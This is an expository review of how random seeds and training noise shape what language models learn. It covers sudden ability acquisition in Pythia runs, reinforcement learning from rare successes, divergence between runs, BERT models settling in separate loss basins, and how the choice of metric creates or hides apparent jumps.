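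The models with accuracy near 0% scored far below guessing because they failed to answer in the required format. Many models in the upper cluster scored close to 25%, which a model can reach by guessing in that format. The two clusters therefore mainly separate models that had learned to answer with one of the options from models that had not. This difference in behaviour is real, but it reflects a much narrower skill than MMLU is meant to test.

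The 80 runs also share everything the original model had learned in its other layers. They show how often a damaged model relearns a skill, and independent pretraining runs could vary more, less or in other ways. With 10% MMLU data, runs of the larger model, which has 1.5 billion weights, did not split into two clusters, and all scored around or above 25%. But the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. The number of larger models is also uncertain, because the main text gives 80 per mix and an appendix gives 20.

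### Ten seeds at five sizes of Pythia

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used the PolyPythias runs. These are complete, separate pretraining runs, which let the researchers examine whether each run acquired an ability and when.

One of their tests gives the model a string of numbers and then the same string again without its last number, which the model has to supply. A run has the ability if the right token is the most probable one at the final checkpoint. To find when a run acquired the ability, the researchers test a checkpoint in the middle of training, then search the earlier half if the model passes and the later half if it fails. Eight tests are enough to search all 154 checkpoints. This method works only if a model keeps the ability once it has it, which the researchers report was true in practice. They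 record the time as the midpoint between the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it, so a model that fails at step 19,000 and succeeds at step 20,000 gets a time of 19,500.

All ten runs learned to complete the string at 160 and 410 million weights, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at widely different times. These averages probably understate the difference in speed between sizes, because they leave out the slowest runs, those that never learned the task.

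Baherwani and colleagues found the same general pattern on three other tests: repeating a word fragment from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and deciding which of two people received something. Even models of about 124 million weights often could not do the last of these. The repetition test is close to what an induction head does, and even small models passed it early in training.

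Each test uses a single prompt because different prompts for the same task gave different times, which made the changes harder to study. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy and learn to recognise when to copy at different points. Using a single prompt also affects the success rate. When the researchers analysed several copying prompts at 410 million weights, they included only runs that solved all of them, and only seven of the ten seeds appear. The finding that all ten runs succeed therefore holds for one prompt but probably not for copying in general. Even for that prompt, ten successes are weak evidence that every run would succeed, since ten runs that each had a 75% chance of success would all succeed about 6% of the time.

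The times are also imprecise, because most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article on the same research, describes a run with 410 million weights in which the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints. The rise could have taken ten steps or nearly a thousand. The researchers tested their own models every ten steps, but they trained only four seeds per condition for only 5,000 steps, and none of these models learned to copy the string.

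The research attributes the variation to the starting weights, but the seeds van der Wal and colleagues used also change the training batches. Some runs may therefore have learned copying late because of the text in their batches.

### Attention patterns from a later checkpoint

To find out what changed when an ability arrived, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the checkpoint before. A head's output on a given text is

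output = S V

where S contains the attention each token pays to the others and V contains the information that the head can carry from each token. The researchers ran the prompt through the later model, recorded S for one head, and used it in place of the earlier model's own S. Everything else in the earlier model stayed the same. They did this for one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the right token rose.

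Giving the earlier model the later attention patterns of the top 16 heads together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. For the string of numbers, two heads were enough to produce most of the gain. Before the change, both spread their attention fairly evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use these patterns, so the researchers conclude that learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

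This conclusion may be too narrow. A head computes its attention from the output of earlier layers, so the later pattern can include the effects of changes elsewhere in the model. If an induction head attends to the right token because a previous-token head has started working, replacing the induction head's pattern with the later one supplies the benefit of both. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on one prompt and measured the combined effect on that same prompt. Measuring it on a different prompt would be a stricter test.

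The heads partly carry over from prompt to prompt. Of the top 16 heads for one copying prompt, an average of 6 were also among the top 16 for another, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. In one seed the overlap was only 2. (The rankings leave out heads that merely came to attend more to the first token from every position.)

These results are compatible with those of Singh and colleagues, whose network still learned abruptly when it had one attention pattern from the start. Baherwani and colleagues replaced patterns just before the ability appeared, when the model could already have learned the other parts of the circuit.

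### Finding three positions among sixteen

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also made up a task that has one. The input is 16 random bits, and the network has to output 16 new ones. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. In matrix form, the rule is

output = A × input (mod 2)

Each row of the matrix A contains three ones, which mark the input positions that affect one output bit. There are 16 × 15 × 14 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 560 ways to choose three of the 16 positions. The network has to find the right three for every row, and each row is a small version of the sparse parity problem.

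A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the rows one at a time. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from nearly even attention to patterns that together covered the right positions for one row. With other seeds, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times, as one would expect of tasks that are equally hard and do not depend on each other.

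The researchers then added a constant times A to the attention scores, which pushed every head towards the right positions, and the network learned smoothly and almost at once. When eight positions mattered for each bit, a network without this change made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with it learned the task in under 1,000. This is stronger evidence for the bottleneck than the Pythia experiments, because the researchers knew the right pattern beforehand.

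*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* attributes the difficulty to the number of possible patterns. With 16 input bits, that number peaks at 12,870 per row when eight positions are relevant, which is also about where the task is hardest. But the number of patterns cannot be the whole explanation. With 32 input bits, networks almost always failed unless one position or all 32 mattered. These failures appear to include the case of two relevant positions, which has only 496 possible patterns per row, fewer than the 560 that networks could handle with 16 bits.

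With the total width fixed at 128, many small heads learned the task better than a few large ones, and even 128 one-dimensional heads learned it quickly. The article compares heads to lottery tickets, each of which might find the right pattern. If each head had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 57% with eight heads and 81% with 16. This would explain why larger models acquire abilities more often and earlier.

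The comparison is only a hypothesis, though. Barak and colleagues ruled out random search for sparse parity, and Zhang and colleagues attributed the benefit of extra heads in simplified attention models to the heads' starting weights, not to independent searches. Size alone did not help on the 16-bit task, since networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. The Pythia models become both deeper and wider with size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of heads.

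Longer texts probably make the search harder as well. In a second artificial task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the network has to infer the rule. The rule is equally simple for rows of any length, but the plateau grew with the length, and with 512 cells the networks learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. They kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so networks with longer rows also saw fewer examples per step. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025) combine a theoretical model with experiments on small transformers and find that the time at which such focused attention appears follows power laws.

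### Reinforcement learning from rare successes

After pretraining, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it solves a problem. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, ran enough of these experiments to measure success rates, though with small models and an artificial game.

In the game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, opens it. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that a particular lock has changed rises to 21% after the key fails once and to 57% after it fails twice. It is then better to try the hammer. The researchers trained models with 10.7 million weights on 9 million such games and varied how often the players in those games switched to the hammer in time.

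They then used GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that group. It can therefore learn to switch tools only from groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and succeeded.

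The researchers tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and pair of tools. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on only some. When the switch was most common in the pretraining games, making up 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch on most of the rules. When it made up at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because using the key usually earned a reward.

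Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a single number, which they calculate before reinforcement learning starts, predicts the chance of success. If the model wins by switching with probability p on a given problem, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The expected number of successful groups is the sum of each group's chance of success. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the skill was 10% when this number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80.

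The formula explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. Suppose 5% of the locks have changed and the model wins 2% of its attempts on those locks. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, there are 1,280 groups with changed locks, and about 99 of them should contain a win. In groups of 256, there are only 20 groups with changed locks, so even though nearly all of them contain a win, there are only about 20 successful groups. In the experiments, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

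The researchers fitted the curve to all 400 runs, including those with different group sizes and repeated problems, so its good fit to those cases does not show that it could have predicted them. The same count also worked in 910 further runs with other learning rates, optimisers and model sizes, but the number of groups needed for an even chance changed.

Some of the runs that had failed earlier succeeded with more training. When the pretraining games showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it after four or eight times as much reinforcement learning. Failure in the original runs therefore did not mean that the models could not learn it. Chance still plays a part, since the same starting model could learn the skill with one group size and fail with another.

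### Large models after pretraining

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied the same kind of training on a much larger model, OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights. They trained checkpoints from different points in its pretraining on arithmetic problems for 500 steps each. Starting from an early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points over four runs. Starting from a later checkpoint, after 3,896 billion tokens, accuracy rose from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5%.

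Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best training runs. Pretraining had apparently brought the second checkpoint closer to the ability without improving its answers.

They also gave rewards at random, regardless of which answers were right. Accuracy started at 13.5% from a checkpoint shortly after the training data had shifted to a more selective mix, and four of eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the question itself prompts some useful behaviour, which random rewards sometimes strengthen by chance.

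Eight runs can show that the outcome is uncertain, but the success rate could still be anywhere between roughly 20% and 80%. The average effect of random rewards also varied with the starting checkpoint, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across twelve checkpoints from this later period. Several of the paper's comparisons use the best run. The best result tends to improve as more runs are added, and it does not show how often a run does that well.

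*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by sudden improvement when models with 4 and 14 billion weights learn programming puzzles through reinforcement learning. Abrupt learning therefore also occurs in larger models after pretraining. But the paper compares models and tasks, so its results do not show how much the timing would change with the seed.

Studies of fine-tuning mostly measure the spread of final scores. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tests and found a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points on one of them (a variance of 18.22). Five scores are too few to show whether the runs form two clusters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs with the same settings had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with so few runs the true value could be anywhere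 from 2.3 to 27.7. Between 3% and 41% of each run's responses lacked the requested answer line, so, as with MMLU, a difference between seeds may partly reflect whether a model follows the answer format.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates how many runs a reliable comparison needs in reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain in average score takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. When runs either succeed or fail, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one with the same reliability takes about 93 runs of each method, and distinguishing 30% from 70% takes about 24. None of these studies of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in large models has nearly enough runs to measure how often runs acquire a capability.

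## Runs with equal scores and different behaviour

Runs that all acquire a capability can still behave differently. Networks that add perfectly modulo 113 differ only in their internal workings, because the test covers every possible question. Most tests cover far fewer of the possible questions, so two classifiers with the same accuracy may have learned different rules that happen to agree on the test questions. Two language models with the same loss may also predict different words.

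### How the predictions of different runs diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of different runs differ. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q for the next word w:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w))

Suppose only two words are possible. Run A gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, while run B gives each of them 0.5. The divergence of A from B is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, and the divergence of B from A is about 0.22. The divergence is zero only if the two runs give identical probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes.

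Correlation can be a misleading measure of how similar two runs' predictions are. Before training, both runs give every token almost the same probability, so their predictions are nearly the same. But the correlation is close to zero, because it depends only on the tiny differences between tokens, which are random in each run.

The divergence between seeds went through four stages:

| Stage | Steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
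|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | Hardly changes | Almost equal probabilities for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | Falls steeply | Probabilities close to each token's overall frequency |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | Rises steeply | Probabilities that begin to depend on the context |
| Slow reconvergence | After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Increasing use of distant context |

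Runs behave most alike when the models have learned little more than how common each token is. The models in all the runs can learn these frequencies from a small sample of text. Once they start to use context, they do so differently in each run.

Larger models reconverged faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverged, ending training about as far apart as they had started. Divergence stayed fairly low on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", and was higher on nouns, adjectives and rare tokens. On rare tokens, runs were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. The average therefore hides large differences between tokens. In the study's examples, divergence is about 0.01 for the word ending "ptions" and 2.87 for the fragment "LEY".

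The stage boundaries are approximate, because each checkpoint that Fehlauer and colleagues used is twice as far into training as the one before. The cause of the last change is uncertain. They suggest that induction heads, which form at about step 2,000, may stabilise training. But van der Wal and colleagues place the end of the learning-rate warm-up at about the same step. The learning rate then falls for the rest of training, which could also slow the drift between runs. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the three smallest models share the same learning rates but converge to different degrees, so the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, though it could still explain why the change comes at about step 2,000.

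They found a similar pattern when models had to choose the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair. The last two stages also appeared in the MultiBERTs, whose intermediate checkpoints begin too late to show the first two.

### Getting closer to the data while moving apart

The loss of the Pythia models fell throughout training, including the period when the seeds diverged. This is possible because the loss depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next, while the divergence also depends on how a model spreads the rest. Suppose the right word is "tea" and there are three alternatives:

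| Word | Both runs, early | Run 1, later | Run 2, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| milk | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| wine | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| water | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20 in both runs, but the divergence between them rises from zero to 0.64, and they now make different mistakes.

Two runs must make similar predictions only when both are close to the true probabilities. With an ordinary measure of distance, two runs can be no further apart than the sum of their distances from the true probabilities. KL divergence can break this rule, but it is also zero when both runs match the true probabilities exactly. Larger models fit the data better, which may be why they reconverge more. Rare tokens have few training examples, so runs can differ more on them.

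### Agreement on multiple-choice questions

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that PolyPythias runs gave to multiple-choice questions. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two runs choose each of four options equally often, they agree on 25% of the questions by chance. A κ of 0.7 then means they agree on 77.5% of the questions, and a κ of 0.5 means 62.5%.

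Van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed with seed 0 and found that agreement (κ) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. The finished models had similar accuracies, apart from the two outliers at 410 million weights. But with four equally common options, a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models gave different answers to more than a third of the questions.

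Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong default answers, so the high agreement at step 1,000 may not reflect shared knowledge. For example, a model that has learned mainly word frequencies might prefer whichever option has the most common words. Cohen's kappa doesn't correct for this preference. It adjusts for how often each run chooses each position, which accounts for a habit such as always choosing the first option, but the option with the most common words changes position from question to question.

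Two other results fit this explanation. At step 1,000, accuracy had only begun to improve, and a run's answers agreed less with its own final answers (κ of about 0.5) than with other seeds' answers at the same step. But runs might also agree early because they learn the same easy questions first, as Hacohen and colleagues found with images. Measuring agreement separately on questions the runs get right and questions they get wrong would help distinguish shared knowledge from shared defaults.

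Agreement between runs changes somewhat differently for answers than for probabilities. In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, the predicted probabilities were most alike at about step 256, well before κ peaked. In the larger models, the probabilities later became more alike again, while agreement on answers stayed about the same. A run's probabilities can change considerably without changing which option ranks highest, and a small change can reverse the order of two nearly equal options.

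### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports differences between runs that are much more systematic than disagreement on individual questions, which could be mostly chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of one trained BERT model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

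On ordinary test pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, compared with about 72% expected if they made their mistakes independently. All the runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words occur there. This fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object. For example, "The lawyer thanked the doctor" does not imply "The doctor thanked the lawyer". On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, where guessing would give 50%. Test-set noise could explain part of the small spread in ordinary scores, as *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found for BERT on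 another task, but it could not explain a range this wide.

HANS has six main categories, and the runs were reasonably consistent on five of them. In the sixth, which includes the swaps, the second sentence rearranges words from the first and does not follow from it. The runs' accuracy on this category ranged from 5% to 55%. The ordinary test apparently contains too few such pairs to distinguish runs that rely on shared words from runs that use grammar more.

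McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on an artificial task in which 50 networks all scored above 99% on ordinary test examples but ranged from almost 0% to over 90% on new kinds of input. Their own experiment showed similar variation with natural training text that nobody had selected to be ambiguous. They suggested that the loss surface has many low points that fit the training data about equally well, and that different runs end up in different ones.

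### Separate regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 models. They mixed the weights θ_A and θ_B of two models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. The barrier between the models is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses:

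barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If two models each have a loss of 0.4 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.5. If there is no barrier, the models are in the same low-loss region, or basin, at least along the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the highest barrier on any part of each line and found two basins, one with 88 models and one with 12.

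| Average accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger basin | Smaller basin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS pairs with rearranged words | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

None of the 12 models in the smaller basin got more than about 16% of the rearranged pairs right. They seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger basin were more sensitive to grammar, but they used a different shortcut and accepted any grammatical unit of the first sentence as true. For example, they tended to classify "The train stopped" as following from "If the train stopped, the man woke". Many of the models that did well on such pairs were in the smaller basin, so its models were not worse at everything.

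The averages and standard deviations imply that a model's basin accounts for only about 30% of the variance in accuracy on rearranged pairs. The rest is variation within the basins, mainly the larger one. The basins also differ by half a percentage point in ordinary scores. That difference is small, but it is 2.5 standard deviations, so the basins could also reflect how well the models had learned the task in general. Juneja and colleagues discuss this possibility and argue that the results on grammatical units count against it.

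The other tasks provide weaker evidence. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, 100 fine-tuned models again fell into two basins, but the basins' average F1 scores on a diagnostic set with rearranged words differed only slightly (0.436 and 0.424). On a test of grammatical acceptability, only one of 48 models was outside the main basin. It did better than the others on unfamiliar kinds of sentence, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

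Juneja and colleagues also followed the question-pair models during fine-tuning. Models near the middle of either basin moved further towards its centre, while some near the edge of the smaller basin drifted towards the larger one. Longer fine-tuning would therefore probably not bring all the models into the same basin. Models that started from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, did better on rearranged pairs and showed no clear basins. Training the classifier alone before the rest of the network also largely removed the separation into basins in BERT.

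Later work confirms parts of this account. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) examines the same 100 models by stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. It describes dividing the models by basin as essentially equivalent to dividing them by HANS score, which is probably too strong. If scores in the larger basin follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its 88 models do no better on rearranged pairs than the best model in the smaller basin. Further tests of these 100 models also cannot show whether another set would divide in the same way.

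Kwok and colleagues found barriers between fine-tuned copies of other BERT models and of the language model OLMo. This supports the claim that fine-tuned language models can end up in separate basins. They did not test whether models in different basins follow different rules.

### Data that fit two rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, and controlled which rules the training data supported. For example, "The dog will chase the cat that can run" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can run?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary.

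Given "The dog that can bark will sleep", the hierarchical rule produces "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", and the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" The training questions and the ordinary test contained only sentences for which both rules give the same result. A separate test contained only sentences for which the results differ, so a model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

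The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and these statements could favour one rule. In "The dog that can bark will sleep", a clause separates the subject from its verb, which linguists call centre embedding. To predict "will", a model must track which noun belongs to which verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the cat, the extra clause comes at the end, so a model can predict the verb from nearby words.

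Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on each data set, and all the models reached 100% on the ordinary test. None of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule when the data had no centre-embedded statements to copy. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most runs strongly favoured that rule. When the copied statements were mixed, for example with 10% right-branching, some runs settled on one rule, some on the other, and some on neither.

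The runs that settled on neither rule swung back and forth during training. Qin and colleagues measured this by the average change in accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints, which were 2,000 steps apart:

total variation = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here T is the set of checkpoints. A run that swings between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a total variation of about 0.6. One that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of less than 0.01.

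In these mixtures, every stable run ended at 100% or 0%. This is partly expected, because a run that stays near either limit has little room to vary, but a run could also have stayed close to 50%, and none did. The two clusters were clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs, whose final scores depend on where in a swing training stops. McCoy and colleagues tested their models only after fine-tuning, so some of their scores could also depend on when training stopped. A model that scored 30% on rearranged pairs might have had a fixed but imperfect rule, or its accuracy might have been changing from one checkpoint to the next.

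The variety of the data also mattered. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 centre-embedded statements but changed how many different sentence structures they contained:

| Different structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable; the model uses the hierarchical rule only on structures it has seen |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with large differences between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable; the model uses the hierarchical rule generally |

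A run can therefore be stable without having learned a general rule. The same three patterns appeared when 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, except that in this case varied data led to the linear rule.

A second task supports the finding about centre embedding. Four-layer models had to change a verb from the past to the present tense, which requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural. In the training data, the subject always agreed in number with the noun that might be confused with it. With 5% centre-embedded sentences, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching sentences where the two nouns differed in number. As the share increased to 50%, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule.

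Zhao, Qin and colleagues also found two groups of runs in their experiments with statements and questions, so the basic finding has held up in further training runs on this kind of task. However, it comes from an artificial language with 72 words, and natural text is rarely so ambiguous between two rules. The ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, because every run scored perfectly whichever rule it followed.

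### When runs part

Comparing separate runs doesn't show when their differences become hard to undo, so Kwok and colleagues disturbed one of two identical copies of a small image classifier at different points in training. Both copies then trained in exactly the same way, so any difference at the end had to come from that one disturbance.

They disturbed the weights either by adding random noise in proportion to the usual size of the starting weights, or by adding a rescaled gradient from an extra batch, which moves the weights in a direction that training might take anyway. The disturbances ranged from a change to a single weight to 10% or more of the scale of the starting weights.

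At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% of that scale led to a large barrier between the finished networks. The same disturbance had much less effect when applied after 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% of the scale produced any barrier. At the start, noise and gradients both caused large barriers, so the sensitivity came mainly from the state of the network. Later, the direction of the disturbance mattered more.

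Two networks can compute the same function even if there is a barrier between them, because reordering a network's hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change its output. Suppose a network adds up two ReLU units, one with input weight 1 and one with input weight −1. Its output is the absolute value of the input. A second network with the units in the opposite order gives the same output. But averaging the two networks' weights makes both input weights zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero, and the difference in neuron order alone creates a barrier.

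Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but this did not reduce the barriers. The algorithm may have missed a better order, although in other studies it had reduced barriers even between networks with different starting weights. Juneja and colleagues ran a similar check within the attention heads of their BERT models, and the best match left the neurons where they were.

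Two other measures suggest real differences. Kwok and colleagues used Angular CKA to compare the finished networks' internal responses to the same images. It gives an angle of 0 for identical patterns of response and π/2 for completely dissimilar ones. Earlier and larger disturbances led to larger angles. Averaging the outputs of the original and disturbed copies gave higher accuracy for more dissimilar pairs, which suggests that the copies made different mistakes. This last result did not hold for the fine-tuned image transformers.

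A longer warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network made the networks less sensitive to disturbances, while Adam and weight decay made them more sensitive. Even combining a long warm-up with a wide network did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at the start. Neither the barriers nor the distances between the weights grew exponentially, although the name "butterfly effect" suggests such growth, as in models of the weather.

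The PolyPythias runs were different networks from step 0, but their predictions looked alike at step 256 because all of them had learned similar word frequencies. Runs can therefore diverge long before their predictions do, so these results do not show when these runs diverged.

Pretrained networks generally withstood larger disturbances than networks with random weights. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers, but sometimes made it less stable for language models. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000, the last checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of five language tasks. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems. These results contrast with Juneja and colleagues' results for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa differs from BERT in more than the length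 of its pretraining.

Disturbances earlier in fine-tuning also produced larger barriers, so chance events near the beginning probably have the most influence on which basin a model reaches. Kwok and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned copies on diagnostic sentences such as subject–object swaps, so their results do not show whether a small early disturbance can also change which rule a model follows.

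## How measurement creates or hides stages and variation

Two runs with the same score can behave differently, and a single run can seem to learn suddenly or gradually depending on how a researcher scores it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models improve gradually, and that the choice of metric produces the apparent jump. They compared models of different sizes, but their mathematical argument also applies to successive checkpoints of one run.

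### Exact-match scores

Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is pᴸ, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
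| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The exact-match score gains 11 points when accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and another 79 when that accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99. On a plot of exact-match scores, the first improvement looks like a plateau and the second like a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models in two ways on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The exact-match score jumped with model size, but the number of token changes needed to correct an answer fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scores, exact match or right-or-wrong multiple choice. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so a lack of other scores doesn't explain this high share.

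A test with few questions makes the plateau look even flatter. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-question test 91% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers admit is not true. For example, a model that can't carry gets several digits wrong in the same sums. If every wrong answer had all its tokens wrong, an accuracy of 0.90 per token would also give an exact-match score of 0.90. Researchers can't calculate one score from the other, so they have to measure both.

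### Probabilities, log-odds and formats

A continuous score, such as the probability p of the right answer, can also make steady learning look sudden. If the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise at a constant rate from −6 to 0.4, p goes from 0.002 to 0.06 in the first half of that time and from 0.06 to 0.6 in the second.

Cross-entropy loss exaggerates changes at low probabilities. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.002 to 0.02 lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

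Some jumps remain on every scale. In one of the Pythia runs that learned to copy a string, the probability of the right token rose from near zero to about 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints. If that probability was 0.01 at the earlier checkpoint, the log-odds rose by about 5 within 1,000 steps, so the jump was not just the end of a slow, steady climb. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of addition runs even with a continuous loss.

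*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The last two measures are continuous. They use the probability scale, but this scale distorts little between 0.25, the chance level with four options, and about 0.6, so the jump is probably not an effect of the scale.

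As in the MMLU runs of Zhao and colleagues, though, the jump may mainly show that a model has learned the answer format. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested their models on MMLU in two formats. In the standard format, the model sees all the options and answers with a letter. In the cloze format, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. The standard-format score of a model with 13 billion weights jumped after about 800 billion tokens, under both right-or-wrong and continuous scoring, but its cloze score had improved earlier. After 210 billion tokens, ten smaller models averaged 25.9% on the standard format, barely above guessing, and 37.5% on the cloze format. They had evidently learned some of the answers but could not yet pick the right letter.

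The best measure therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Can people use the model's answers? | Exact match or accuracy, in the format they need |
| Is the model getting closer to the right answers? | Log-odds or loss on the right answers; number of wrong tokens |
| Does the model lack the knowledge or only the format? | The same questions in another format |
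| Has a particular mechanism formed? | Attention patterns, ablations, progress measures |

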